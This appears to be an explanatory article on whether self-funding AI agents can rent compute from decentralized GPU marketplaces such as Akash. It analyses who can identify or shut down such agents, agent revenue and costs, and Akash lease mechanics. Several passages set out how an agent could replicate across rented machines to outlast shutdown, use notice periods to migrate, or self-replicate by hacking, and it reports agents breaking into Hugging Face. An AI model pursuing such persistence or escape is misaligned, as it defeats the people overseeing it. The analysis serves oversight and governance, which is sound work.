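# Decentralized GPU marketplaces as a source of compute for self-funding AI agents

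## What a self-funding agent buys and who sells it

A self-funding agent is an AI system that pays its running costs from money it earns and controls. It typically combines a large language model with a program that can browse the web, run code and make payments, and it keeps its money in a cryptocurrency wallet. Any person or program that holds the wallet's secret key can spend from it. The agent still needs a computer to run on and stops if nobody pays for one, so anyone who sells it computing has some power over it.

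A GPU marketplace is a network that matches renters of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models) with many independent owners. Akash, io.net and Render all work roughly this way, often with payment in cryptocurrency. Some promoters advertise something close to software that rents machines from strangers with no accountable person on either side of the deal. P2P Foundation's *Sovereignty in Machine Intelligence* reproduces a text about the agent Navir, which supposedly sets up its own deployments on Akash and is "not hosted, owned, or controlled by any single entity". The text advertises a project with its own token, and the nodes Navir runs on do have owners.

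### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates resources to sustain its own operation, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It has four properties. It works without real-time human oversight (operational independence). It obtains, manages and spends enough money or credit to keep running without a fixed human sponsor (resource autonomy). It can move or copy itself between machines, so no single party can easily shut it down (persistence). It can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change (adaptive capability).

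*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) used "self-sovereign" more loosely, tying it to ownership of a wallet's private keys. Under the newer definition, the agent must also cover its costs and survive the loss of a machine.

Qu and colleagues arrange the path to that point in four levels:

1. Tool-assisted agents can browse, run code and call outside services, but a sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing and the means of payment. The sponsor can end such an agent by stopping the process or revoking its credentials.
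2. Economically self-sustained agents hold and spend their own funds, and their expected revenue at least covers their running costs.
3. Replication-persistent agents can rent new machines, transfer their keys and memory there and carry on. A family of copies lasts as long as new ones appear faster than anyone takes the old ones down.
4. Fully self-sovereign agents can also change their own code and strategies, test the changes and put them into use.

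A self-funding agent is at level 2. Its balance is recorded on a blockchain, which many computers maintain together, but the program that decides how to spend the balance runs on one host or behind one account. If the host switches off the machine, the money stays in the wallet and nothing is left running to spend it. A larger balance doesn't make an agent with one server harder to stop. To remove this dependence, the agent has to reach level 3, which requires someone willing to rent out a second machine, and then a third.

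Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed, partly because it was difficult for an agent to earn enough. Escaping human control does not by itself make an agent self-sovereign. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The newsletter Hyperdimensional calls those agents rogue but not truly sovereign, because they did not copy their weights (the numbers that make up a model) or try to obtain replacement compute.

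### What the agent has to buy

Qu and colleagues list an agent's costs as inference, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and money wasted on failed attempts. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. An agent buys a lot of it because nearly every step of its work requires a call to a model. The agent's own program sends prompts, carries out the replies and checks the wallet. It needs much less computing power and can run on an ordinary server without a GPU. Storage holds the files, memory and code the agent needs after a restart.

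The agent also needs sellers that accept payment from software. Qu and colleagues point to OpenRouter and AI/ML API, two services that sell access to language models and accept cryptocurrency. They also mention x402, a protocol that lets a web service respond to a request with a bill that a program can pay in stablecoins. A stablecoin is a crypto token whose issuer aims to keep its value equal to that of a currency.

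This list doesn't include GPUs because when an agent calls a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the provider runs the GPUs and the price of the call covers them. The agent needs its own GPU only if it runs an open-weight model itself, meaning a model whose parameters anyone can download. Bankless, a crypto publication, considers running models locally unrealistic for most hobbyists, but the hardware requirements are falling. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) gives the example of a Mac Mini that runs a compressed model with 27 billion parameters.

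GPU marketplaces matter mainly to agents that run open-weight models and have no suitable hardware available. An agent that buys inference from a model company has little use for a rented GPU, and the company can close its account. Running an open-weight model removes that dependence on a model company. An agent that owned its hardware would still depend on whoever houses the machine, such as a person with a Mac Mini on their desk.

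### From one cloud company to several sellers

A cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) holds the customer's account, sends the bill, writes the terms of use, runs the scheduling software and controls the machines, so one court order can cover all of these functions. A GPU marketplace splits them among parties that may know very little about each other.

| Layer | What it supplies | How it could end a rental, in principle |
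|---|---|---|
| Marketplace operator | The software, accounts or scheduling that bring renters and machines together | Close the account or stop assigning jobs |
| Node provider | The machine that runs the job | End the process or unplug the machine |
| Datacenter | Space, power, cooling and a network connection | Cut off the node provider |
| Payment company | A stablecoin, a card payment or an exchange account | Freeze or refuse the money, so that the rental runs out |

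A lease is an agreement under which a node provider runs a renter's job for a price. The orchestration layer is the software that decides which job runs on which machine, and it matters who controls it. According to Hu and Rong, Akash and io.net match buyers with sellers "by protocol rather than by contract". That may well describe how a renter finds a machine, but terms of service may still apply, and a company may still keep the accounts. One would have to check each network's own rules and software to find out.

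*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes io.net and Render as crowdsourced hardware whose owners earn rewards for uptime and performance that the network can verify. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reports that io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. Fake sign-ups in 2024 inflated the registered count. Akash took in about $1 million from leases in the first quarter of 2025.

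One firm may also fill several rows of the table. Wu describes Bitcoin miners that rent power, cooling and buildings to AI cloud companies, which bring their own hardware. These miners may never see who rents the machines. Other former miners own the GPUs and sell the computing themselves, so the same company controls both the building and the job.

A node provider's power also depends on the software. In a conventional cluster, a central manager decides what runs where. *GPUnion* (2025) presents a system for sharing GPUs across a campus in which a central scheduler assigns the work, but each machine's owner can end any running job with a local kill switch, with a grace period for the job to save its progress. The system was designed for a campus rather than a crypto marketplace, so it isn't evidence of what Akash or io.net allow, but it shows that a network can have a shared scheduler and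 still give every owner a veto.

### A proposal to remove the companies

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a system in which agents trade as economic peers of humans, but it contains no experiments. The system has five layers, which cover hardware and energy, identity, tools, payment, and collective governance. GPU owners would register each machine's capacity, price and performance on a blockchain. Agents would bid for GPU time from their own wallets, and smart contracts (programs that a blockchain's computers execute as written) would handle allocation and payment. Agents would also spend their earnings on model access, storage and the labour of other agents.

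Xu argues for a blockchain largely because of what banks and card companies cannot do for software. Banks require identity documents, which an agent does not have, but it can generate a pair of cryptographic keys. A card processor that charges at least $0.30 per payment is impractical for a buyer who owes $0.001 for one model call. Since nobody can sue an agent, a smart contract would hold the buyer's deposit and release it when the seller submits cryptographic proof that the work is complete.

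The weak point is verification, because a smart contract can release money but cannot detect whether a GPU ran the right job. Xu lists efficient proof that a particular model produced a particular output among the open problems. The proposal also depends on accountable people. Xu recommends that liability rest first with the sponsor, the human who created or operates the agent, and shift gradually to insurance and to deposits that agents put up themselves. Xu also suggests circuit breakers that designated safety bodies could use to halt a dangerous agent's transactions.

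### Two meanings of "no accountable counterparty"

An accountable counterparty is a party to the rental that others can name, contact and hold to legal duties. A rental may lack one because the seller does not know who is behind the renter, or because there is no identifiable seller for a court to serve with an order. A marketplace can have either problem without the other.

A hosting company that accepts stablecoins and asks for no name doesn't know whether a person, a firm or an unattended program is renting its server. A judge who wants the program stopped can still write to the company, which can switch off the server that afternoon. If a registered firm instead deploys an agent under its own name, and the agent rents a GPU from an owner known on the network only by a wallet address, the court knows whom to fine. But if the firm has lost control of the agent, the court has no obvious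 person to order to shut it down.

Wu observes that existing regulation can assign responsibility when a company deploys an agent, and says the unresolved cases involve anonymous developers who use decentralised infrastructure. Those cases may combine both problems, depending on who runs the infrastructure.

In their paper on governing decentralised AI, Hu and Rong draw a related distinction between an "accountability gap", where nobody can identify the principal (the person or organisation responsible for the agent), and an "incapacitation gap", where the principal is known but cannot alter the running system. Their example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a service for obscuring the origin of cryptocurrency, which kept operating on the Ethereum blockchain after a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison.

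The example does not apply well to rented GPUs. Ethereum's nodes all execute the same contract, so it keeps running if one of them is switched off. A job on a rented GPU runs on a particular machine, whose owner can stop it even if the agent's creator is in prison, dead or unknown. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area of the machine, can hide the job's contents from the owner, but the owner can still turn the machine off.

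Four questions therefore apply to every party in the chain:

- Can it identify the renter?
- Can it refuse the renter?
- Can it stop a job that is already running?
- Can a court or regulator compel it to do so?

The ability to identify a renter and the ability to end a job often belong to different parties. A node provider may be able to end a job without knowing who the renter is, while a payment company may know its customer's name but have no access to the machine. A legal order achieves nothing if the party that receives it lacks the technical means to obey, and a party with the means may not want to act until it receives an order. These questions need separate answers for Akash, io.net and Render, and for the payment companies and datacenters behind them.

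*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes three functions for the systems around agents: attributing actions to someone, influencing how agents interact with the world, and detecting and remedying harm. These correspond roughly to the first three questions. The question of compulsion is a legal one, and according to the paper, identity tools alone do not determine who is liable.

### Whether the companies can prevent such agents

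Qu and colleagues doubt that central control can prevent self-sovereign agents. They argue that such control "affects prevalence, not existence" because an agent can spread its work across providers and jurisdictions, and with a wallet it doesn't depend on any one sponsor. Liability may deter law-abiding developers, but not those who act anonymously or with malicious intent. They also argue that rarity would not make the agents harmless, since botnets began as a fringe phenomenon too.

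In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design about agents that outlive their owners, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine a still harder case, an agent with no operator to subpoena and no kill switch. Even then, websites can delist the agent, outside data services can refuse it, and stablecoin issuers can freeze its funds. The power to freeze funds matters today because, as Wu reports, stablecoins are the main money that agents use on blockchains, above all USDC. Qu and colleagues are right that nobody can disable a wallet at the protocol level, but Circle, the company that issues USDC, can freeze the USDC inside it.

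Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* recounts that the developer Sigil Wen announced the Automaton, an AI that funds its own existence, and argued that the bottleneck for AI was no longer intelligence but permission. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin disagreed. CryptoRank reported his reply that the Automaton runs on infrastructure from OpenAI and Anthropic, which he considered enough to make the claim of sovereignty inaccurate. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* extends the point to infrastructure operators. An AWS outage in October 2025 showed this kind of dependence in practice. By Wu's account, it took down Coinbase, Robinhood and several other crypto platforms within minutes, while the blockchains kept running.

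The two positions are partly compatible. Buterin's objection is about what an existing agent depends on, while Qu and colleagues' claim is about what remains possible. An agent that replaces Anthropic's model with an open-weight model on a rented GPU no longer depends on the model company, but it now depends on a node provider (probably a datacenter) and perhaps a marketplace operator with an account system. Hu and Rong reply that an agent can be redeployed on decentralised infrastructure once governance pressure rises. At level 2, however, the agent cannot yet redeploy itself, so a person has to move it, and a court can look for that person.

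## Agents that have paid for their own servers

Sigil Wen's *Automaton*, from Conway Research, is an open-source self-funding agent that appeared in February 2026. A person has to install and start it, although Conway advertises it as needing no human operator. That person gives the agent a name, a first instruction and the address of the creator's own wallet. The agent's new wallet starts empty, so someone also has to put in the first money.

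Once running, the program repeats a short cycle. A language model receives its instructions, its credit balance and a history of its actions. It chooses a tool, such as a command line or a payment, and reads the result. A background process keeps checking the balance between cycles.

### How the Automaton spends its money

The agent's balance places it in one of four spending tiers. In the normal tier it uses a frontier model (one of the most capable on sale). In the low-compute tier it switches to a cheaper model, checks its balance less often and drops non-essential tasks. In the critical tier it makes as few model calls as it can and looks for any source of revenue. In the fourth tier, when the balance reaches zero, it stops running and Conway calls it dead. The tiers only make the agent's money last longer. They may even make earning harder, because the agent has to find customers with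 its weakest model when it needs them most.

The agent buys nearly everything from one seller, Conway Cloud. It accepts stablecoins and offers virtual Linux servers, internet domains and access to models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* points out that wallets for agents, x402 payments and the practice of waking an agent at set intervals all existed before Conway combined them. The new part would be selling the server itself to a program without requiring an account or know-your-customer (KYC) identity checks.

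An Automaton with spare money can also copy itself. It rents another virtual server, sends funds to the copy's wallet and writes the copy's first instruction. The copy's server also comes from Conway Cloud, so Conway could shut down many copies about as easily as one. Otherwise, the arrangement resembles level 3 on Qu and colleagues' scale, where an agent survives the loss of any one machine.

### Who could switch an Automaton off

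Conway Cloud is not a marketplace of independent owners. Its founder, Sigil Wen, writes in a note on the project's page that he bought more bare-metal servers (whole physical machines) for it, so he or his company controls at least some of the hardware. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, an unsigned post on the crypto exchange's site, says that only the agent's own program is open source. It also says that Conway's closed servers keep the credit ledger, verify payments and pass the agent's requests to the model companies using Conway's own keys. The post is weak evidence because it is unsigned, but it fits what Conway Research publishes about how the agent buys its services.

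| Party | What it controls | What it could do to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conway | The virtual server, the credit ledger and access to models | Stop it directly |
| A model company, such as Anthropic | Conway's account for its models | Take away one of the models the agent can use |
| The building that houses Conway's servers | Power and network connection | Cut off every agent on those machines |
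| The person who installed the program | The computer, if the agent runs at home | Switch it off |

Conway can refuse to serve an agent and can stop one that is already running. It may have trouble identifying the person behind the agent, since it sells without KYC checks and may see little more than a wallet address. Conway itself can still be held accountable, because it has a name, a publicly known founder and machines in a physical building.

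Model companies can also act against an agent, but less selectively. If Conway pools its customers' requests under its own API keys, Anthropic deals with Conway and not with the individual agent. Anthropic could ask Conway to drop the agent, or it could close Conway's account, which would affect every Automaton that uses Claude. Those agents could then switch to another model on Conway's list, such as the open-weight Kimi K2.5.

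The creator's control over the agent is less clear. Conway Research promises creators full audit rights over every change an agent makes to its own code, and the creator's command-line tool can show the agent's status, display its logs and add money. The published examples include no command to stop the agent. A creator who runs the program at home can close it, but one whose agent runs on Conway Cloud might have to ask Conway to stop it. Audit rights also only let creators review changes after the agent has made them. This is relevant to Vitalik Buterin's objection, reported by Bankless, that agents which "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI" are a step in the wrong direction.

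There is little evidence that any Automaton has covered its own costs. Bankless wrote at the time that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at a meaningful scale. The most detailed account is *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post by Tiphis on a site for programmers. The text claims to be written by an agent called Fortune Cat. According to the post, the agent had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours and had about $7.61 in credit left. It had launched 371 short-lived worker agents, none of which were still running. It used a cheap model by default and planned to send distress signals if its credit fell below ten cents.

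The post has a heading on revenue models that "actually work" but reports no income, and it ends with a request for tips. A reader can't tell who supplied the money the agent spent or how much a human edited the text. At most, the post is evidence that an agent ran on Conway's servers for about ten days.

### Build or die

Much fuller figures come from build or die, a hosting platform for AI agents. It gives each agent a virtual server, a wallet, an email address and a public web address, and shuts the agent down when its credit runs out. The agents earn money by selling small web services, such as price data or summaries of crypto news, to anyone who pays through x402. The operator supplies nearly all the numbers and has an interest in making the agents look active, though the numbers are not flattering.

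build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) lists the eight public agents that had spent the most as of April. All eight were 37 days old. Together they had gone through 3,268 wake cycles, in each of which the agent wakes, looks at its situation, acts and goes back to sleep. They had spent $51.73 on models and infrastructure, or about 1.6 cents per cycle.

The agents' income has to be worked out from their deposits. These range from $15.00 to $15.31, which suggests that each agent started with $15 from a human. The excess over $15 is probably what they earned. For contract-reader and price-feed, it is exactly one cent for every paid call the platform counted, and for bridge-tracker it is off by one cent. If so, the eight agents had earned $1.02 in total, about 2% of what they had spent. They were still running because roughly $69 of the original money was left, enough for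 about 50 more days at the same rate.

The identical deposits and ages also suggest that one person, perhaps the operator, set up all eight. This matters because most of the customers were other agents on the platform. build or die's *Live Bots* showed 14 live agents, 10,906 cycles and 324 service calls in June 2026. At one cent each, those calls would have brought in $3.24. In their posts, bridge-tracker claimed 80 calls from other bots, gas-oracle 59 and news-digest 55. News-digest added "External x402 next!", which implies it hadn't yet found a paying customer outside the platform.

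The results in the operator's showcase are no more impressive. build or die's *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets* describes an agent called theking, which a user had told to dominate the leaderboard. After 26 days and 464 cycles, it had ten partnerships with other agents and had received 49 paid calls from them. It charged one cent per call, so it earned about 49 cents. At the average cost per cycle of the eight agents above, 464 cycles would have cost over $7.

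#### How the runs ended

By May 2026, build or die's *The Graveyard* listed 66 dead agents. Of the 20 at the top of the list, six had exhausted their budgets and five had been killed by users. The other nine entries give no cause. One agent, base-bridge, ran for 950 cycles and, according to its epitaph, never had a caller. Another, paid-api-2, had just received its first call when its user shut it down after 239 cycles. The epitaphs are written for effect and prove little, but the labels show that users chose to shut down a good share of these nominally autonomous agents.

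The platform's maker wrote in an earlier post on Product Hunt's *build or die* page that 13 of the first 23 agents had died. One had spent $11 a day on Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week. Another was supposed to trade crypto but couldn't find its funds at first, so it built a service that sold trading signals for two cents per call and emailed another agent to offer it. The maker says nobody told it to do this. The episode cost 47 cents, so the agent needed 24 sales to recover the money.

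#### How much human help the agents needed

The first money comes from humans. A program can open its own account on the platform, but build or die's *API Reference* states that the account starts with a balance of zero. Somebody has to add money from a verified account or through the card processor Stripe before the program can launch an agent. The owner can later pause the agent, add credit, or kill it and get the unused deposit back. If the agent's credit runs out, the owner has 24 hours to rescue it.

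The operator of build or die can close any account at its discretion, stop the agents and destroy their virtual servers, according to the platform's *Terms of Service* (2026). The wallets would remain, since the platform says it doesn't hold the funds. The operator has since taken all of Season One offline.

The platform build or die advertises an open marketplace with no signup, no middleman and no API key (the password that software uses to call an online service), but according to its technical documentation, almost everything requires an API key. It also advertises no markup on model calls, while the documentation lists their price as cost plus 10%. These contradictions are minor, but they are reason to treat the platform's other claims with care, including the claim that many of its agents earn money.

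### What an agent has to earn

Qu and colleagues set out the condition for self-funding as an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The left side is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a month. The right side is the total of the costs already listed, from inference to failed attempts, over the same period. An agent that doesn't meet the condition is spending money that somebody deposited. One that does can recover from a bad week if it has reserves.

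The inequality implies a problem for agents that sell mainly to each other. When news-digest pays price-feed one cent, price-feed's revenue rises by one cent and so does news-digest's tool cost. Across all agents on the platform, these payments cancel out, but the agents still have to pay outside companies for models and servers. The group therefore runs down its deposits unless money comes in from outside.

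#### Buying inference by the token

Model companies charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Suppose an agent wakes once an hour, and its model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 each time. In the spring of 2026, "build or die" listed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, at $0.80 per million tokens read and $4 per million written. Each wake would then cost two cents, with 1.6 cents for reading and 0.4 cents for writing. The eight agents spent close to that, at 1.6 cents per cycle.

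Over a 30-day month, the agent wakes 720 times and spends $14.40, or $15.84 with the platform's 10% markup. Repeating one attempt in ten would add $1.58, and the smallest server costs $5. The total is about $22 before tools and transaction fees, so at one cent per sale the agent needs roughly 75 sales a day to cover it. Bridge-tracker, the busiest service on the April list, had received 32 calls in total after 37 days.

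An agent must earn much more to cover its costs if it uses a stronger model and is more active. "build or die" estimates monthly costs of $3 to $15 for a lightly active agent on Claude Haiku, and $200 to $2,000 for one that wakes often and uses Claude Opus or GPT-5.

#### Renting GPUs

An agent that runs its own open-weight model pays rent by the hour instead of a price per token, so it owes rent even when the model is idle. If a large model needs eight GPUs and each costs $2 an hour, the rent is $16 an hour, or $11,520 for a 30-day month. The GPU count and hourly price are assumptions chosen for simple arithmetic.

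| Setup | Cost per month | One-cent sales needed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Small model bought by the token, one wake an hour | $22 | 75 |
| MiniMax M2.5 running without a break, at a reported $1 an hour | $720 | 2,400 |
| One rented GPU at an assumed $2 an hour | $1,440 | 4,800 |
| Eight rented GPUs at an assumed $2 an hour each | $11,520 | 38,400 |

Qu and colleagues cite the MiniMax figure as an example of falling costs, and it applies only under certain configurations. Charging more per sale would reduce the number of customers needed in every row. At $1 per sale, the agent with eight GPUs would need 384 customers a day.

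The token buyer could wake more than 520,000 times a month, or about once every five seconds, for the price of those eight GPUs. Renting therefore makes financial sense only if the GPUs are busy nearly all the time. An agent could try to keep them busy by selling inference to others, but it would be competing with companies that specialize in this. It could also rent the GPUs for an hour a day, at $480 a month, but it couldn't respond to anything during the other 23 hours.

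This helps explain why the agents described so far buy their models through a company's account system, even though that company can cut them off. If the model companies and their resellers began to refuse such agents, the agents would have to operate in a far more costly way, and most would probably not survive.

### What agents have earned elsewhere

Other public experiments had similar results, though most of these are also reported by their organisers. In one race, seven coding agents built on different models each received $100 and twelve weeks to build a profitable startup. *AI Startup Race Week 1* reports that they built 764 web pages, wrote 591 blog posts and spent $70 of the $700. One agent had twelve real users, and the others had none. A week later, according to *AI Startup Race Week 2 Results*, all seven had a live product that could take card payments, but none had a customer,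 even though a human was handling distribution for them. Two weeks is early for any startup, so these results are better evidence of which problems appear first than of how the race would end.

Auto Company's *Cycle #96* describes a longer attempt, in which fourteen agents went through 96 cycles of work with no human involved in daily decisions. They built and deployed 25 products, tried twelve ways of reaching customers and ended with no users and no revenue. According to the report, this happened because an AI can build anything but "cannot be a person". If that is right, the shops, social networks and freelance sites where a self-funding agent tries to sell can hold it back, because closing its account cuts off the revenue that would have paid for its servers.

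Two cases are more encouraging for the agents. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes four agents in a project called AI Village that raised $2,000 for charity in 30 days. Humans were in the chat room with them, and the donors were giving to a charity rather than buying a service, so the case shows that agents can attract money under favourable conditions, but not that they can sell. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, or roughly ten cents per post. If it could keep that up, the income would easily cover the costs of the token buyer in the table and even those of the MiniMax agent, but only a small part of the rent for eight GPUs. The money also came through a publishing platform, which could presumably stop paying.

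For paid work in general, Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built to resemble real freelance projects. Agents completed about 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. That score is from 2025, and the models of 2026 are much stronger, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

Even when it was current, a low score didn't show whether an agent could cover its costs. An agent that succeeds once in 40 attempts at a $100 job earns an average of $2.50 per attempt, so it profits if each attempt costs less than that. The main difficulty is that clients would soon stop hiring a freelancer who fails 39 times out of 40. A benchmark would have to count both income and costs to show whether an agent can support itself, and Qu and colleagues noted in April 2026 that the field lacked a comprehensive one.

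### Tests under controlled conditions

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has tested whether models can obtain compute without help. The test is part of RepliBench, a benchmark for the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the five best-performing models in the third quarter of 2025 and finds that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. The results are more trustworthy than most of the evidence above because they are independent of any vendor. However, they are a year old, and a simplified test can't show how a real hosting company would treat an agent after the first complaint.

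A program can also get machines without paying for them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that current open-weight models could already break into simple targets and copy themselves there, but it cautions that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes the most detailed test of purchasing. Its system, EternalSeedBox, is a fleet of rented servers that distributes freely licensed video and uses no language model. Each server holds its own bitcoin, and every twelve hours fixed rules determine whether it extends its lease, pays for a new server or winds down. The growth figures come from running the same code that a live server would use on faithful replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace.

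With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it kept between 40 and 80 servers running over 510 days, as 268 servers started and 190 shut down. So a fairly simple program can manage the renting, at least in a replica of the market, and whether the fleet lasts depends on whether income exceeds rent. The agents on build or die did not earn more than their rent.

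Each new server also inherited a level of caution, with a small random change. This level determined how much money the server had to keep in reserve after paying for another. Dogariu and Pouwelse expected cautious lines to survive better when income paused. They didn't, and less cautious lines multiplied faster in good times, so selection in this simulation favoured servers that spent their money on expansion.

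EternalSeedBox is supposed to run without a human operator once someone has paid for and started the first server, but every server checks a public code repository once a minute and installs whatever it finds there. Whoever controls the repository can change every server with a single update, and could presumably shut them all down the same way. Dogariu and Pouwelse acknowledge that a real deployment would need protection against malicious updates, and a system for users to vote on changes is in development. Voting would keep any one person from controlling the updates, but the company that rents out the servers could still end the leases.

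## Akash: an open auction in which the provider can end the lease

Akash runs on machines owned by independent node providers, who compete for every job in an auction, whereas Conway and build or die each control the servers their agents run on. Greg Osuri and Adam Bozanich founded Akash in 2015. Its blockchain went live in 2020 and it added GPUs in 2023, according to slides from the SoCal Linux Expo (2026). Osuri also heads Overclock Labs, the company that does most of the development.

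Akash runs a reverse auction, in which providers bid to run a job and the renter picks a bid. A renter who pays from a crypto wallet needs only a blockchain address, not a name or an account with Overclock Labs. Overclock Labs can't directly shut down that renter's job, but the provider running it can, usually with a single transaction.

### One rental, step by step

The steps below follow Akash's *Using Console with Your Wallet*, a guide to renting through a website. The guide predates a change in how renters pay, so its deposits are in AKT, Akash's token.

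1. The renter writes a specification of the job. It lists the processors, memory, storage and GPUs the job needs and the container image to run. A container image is a package that holds a program and everything the program needs to start.
2. The renter signs a transaction that posts an order on the blockchain and locks up a deposit, usually 0.5 to 5 AKT. The order shows the hardware requirements but not the image. Confirmation takes about 30 seconds.
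3. The providers' software detects the order, checks for free capacity and submits bids, typically within a minute.
4. The renter compares the bids by price, location and the provider's reputation, and accepts one.
5. A second transaction opens the lease on the blockchain, which takes about 20 seconds.
6. The renter's software sends the provider a manifest, the file that names the container image and its settings. The container starts within another minute.

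The guide's time estimates for the six steps add up to two or three minutes. A program could make any judgement the steps require, so an agent with a funded wallet could in principle complete all six.

The deposit is held in escrow on the blockchain, and the provider is paid from it gradually. A lease has no fixed end date and runs until either party closes it or the money runs out, at which point it closes automatically.

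Akash records orders, bids and leases on the blockchain, according to its call for a new host network. Someone who knows an agent's wallet address can therefore look up the address of the provider that holds its lease, even if nobody knows who created the agent. An investigator would still have to connect the provider's address to a person or firm.

Akash's *GPU Rental Pricing* lists average prices of $2.73 an hour for an H100, a datacenter chip, and $0.36 for an RTX 4090, a gaming card. Over a 30-day month, they cost about $1,966 and $259. Eight H100s would cost $15,725 a month, roughly a third more than at the $2 an hour per GPU assumed earlier. An agent on a single RTX 4090 would have to make 864 one-cent sales a day to cover the card's rent alone.

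### Bidding before seeing the software

A provider bids without knowing what it will run, because it doesn't learn which image the renter will use until the renter has accepted the bid and sent the manifest. Akash describes this in its guide for providers as a "core problem" for anyone who wants to keep certain software off their machines.

Before that point, the provider can judge a job only by the renter's wallet address, the hardware requested and the price. It can decline to bid, and its bidding software includes a script that sets a price for each GPU model. But it can refuse a particular kind of software only by winning the job and then ending the lease.

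A provider that doesn't want to host unattended AI agents would struggle to identify them. An order for one H100 looks the same whether the renter plans to study proteins or run an agent's language model. Once the manifest arrives, the provider can see the name of the container image, but the image may be a program that many businesses also use to serve open-weight models. The renter can also replace the container in a running deployment, so the provider would have to keep checking. A wallet address is more useful for screening, but only if somebody has already linked it to an agent.

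Providers can automate part of this with a script, described in Akash's guide, that searches the manifests on their machines for unwanted images and closes the matching leases. Akash calls the method "suboptimal", partly because the provider's software has to restart after a closure. The script matches only images the provider has listed, so it is better suited to known problems than to agents that have not yet drawn complaints.

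### How a provider ends a job

A provider can end a job after the auction is over by closing its bid. This requires the provider's signing key, Akash's command-line program and a connection to the blockchain, so the provider's owner can do it from almost any computer. Closing the bid terminates the program on the provider's machine, removes the manifest, closes the lease and stops the charges.

The provider cannot close the renter's deployment, which is the blockchain record of the job and the deposit behind it. When the provider ends the lease, the deployment switches from open to paused, and the rest of the deposit stays in escrow. The renter has to close the deployment to get that money back. Ending the lease doesn't start a new auction, so a renter who wants another machine has to reopen the bidding.

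A provider that ends the lease could strand an agent that keeps its only copy and wallet key on the rented machine, because nothing would be left to reclaim the deposit. An agent that runs its main program on a cheap server elsewhere and rents a GPU only for its model could reopen the bidding within minutes.

An agent can also lose its machine even when the provider has no objection to it. Akash warns providers that leases may disappear during maintenance if they don't stop their service first. Renters often blamed the provider when a lease closed, even if their own money had run out. Akash's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024) proposed showing them the cause, and Akash completed that change in June 2026. The cause matters to an agent because running out of money and losing a provider call for different responses.

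### Notice periods

Until 2026, a provider that wanted to shut a machine down could either cut the renter off at once or wait for the renter to leave. Akash Enhancement Proposal (AEP) 82, *Resource Reclamation*, added the option of a notice period. Akash marked the proposal complete on 11 June 2026.

Renter and provider agree on the notice period during the auction. A renter may require a minimum, and the blockchain then rejects bids that offer less. A provider may also offer notice even if the renter doesn't require it. The default limits are one hour and 30 days, and AKT holders can vote to change them.

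If a lease requires 24 hours' notice, a provider that wants to replace its hardware might give notice at noon on Monday, stating its reason. The blockchain then rejects any attempt by the provider to close the lease until noon on Tuesday. During those 24 hours, the renter keeps paying the full rate but can leave at any time, and the lease ends immediately if the renter's deposit runs out. After the 24 hours, either party can close the lease.

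A provider that never agreed to a notice period can still close the lease without warning. An agent would presumably prefer bids that include notice, since 24 hours is plenty of time for it to rent a second machine and copy its files and keys there. Akash introduced notice periods for ordinary customers with maintenance problems, but they also make it easier for an agent to reach level 3 on Qu and colleagues' scale, where it survives the loss of any one machine.

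AEP-82 has no exception for court orders or illegal content. If a judge orders a provider to stop an agent today and the lease requires 30 days' notice, the provider cannot close the lease on the blockchain in time. But the provider runs the machine, so it can delete the container or cut the power, although the blockchain would still show the lease as open. Akash's provider guide calls such a mismatch a "dangling deployment", which normally results from a communication fault.

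The notice period restricts what a provider can do on the blockchain but not what it does to its own hardware, so a provider could stop delivering compute before the period ends. That would break its agreement with the renter and might damage its reputation, but AEP-82 sets no fine for it. The renter would then have little reason to keep a deposit in the lease.

### Attempts at content moderation

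Akash's developers have worked on better screening tools since at least 2022. The *Content Moderation Working Group*, whose leads included Bozanich and Anil Murty, met five times between 22 December 2022 and 28 February 2023. The group aimed to give providers control over the applications on their systems, and its first listed goal was to agree on the problem it was trying to solve.

In March 2023, Akash's *Praetor (Provider Client) Funding* requested about $50,000 from the community pool, a fund that AKT holders control. Praetor is a tool for managing a provider's machines. Its team promised a moderation interface, based on the working group's specification, that would let providers close leases, refuse particular wallets and ban particular images. The team expected the whole plan to take five months.

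Akash lists that proposal as final, with a completion date one week after its creation. The date must refer to the funding decision, so it isn't evidence that the team finished the tools.

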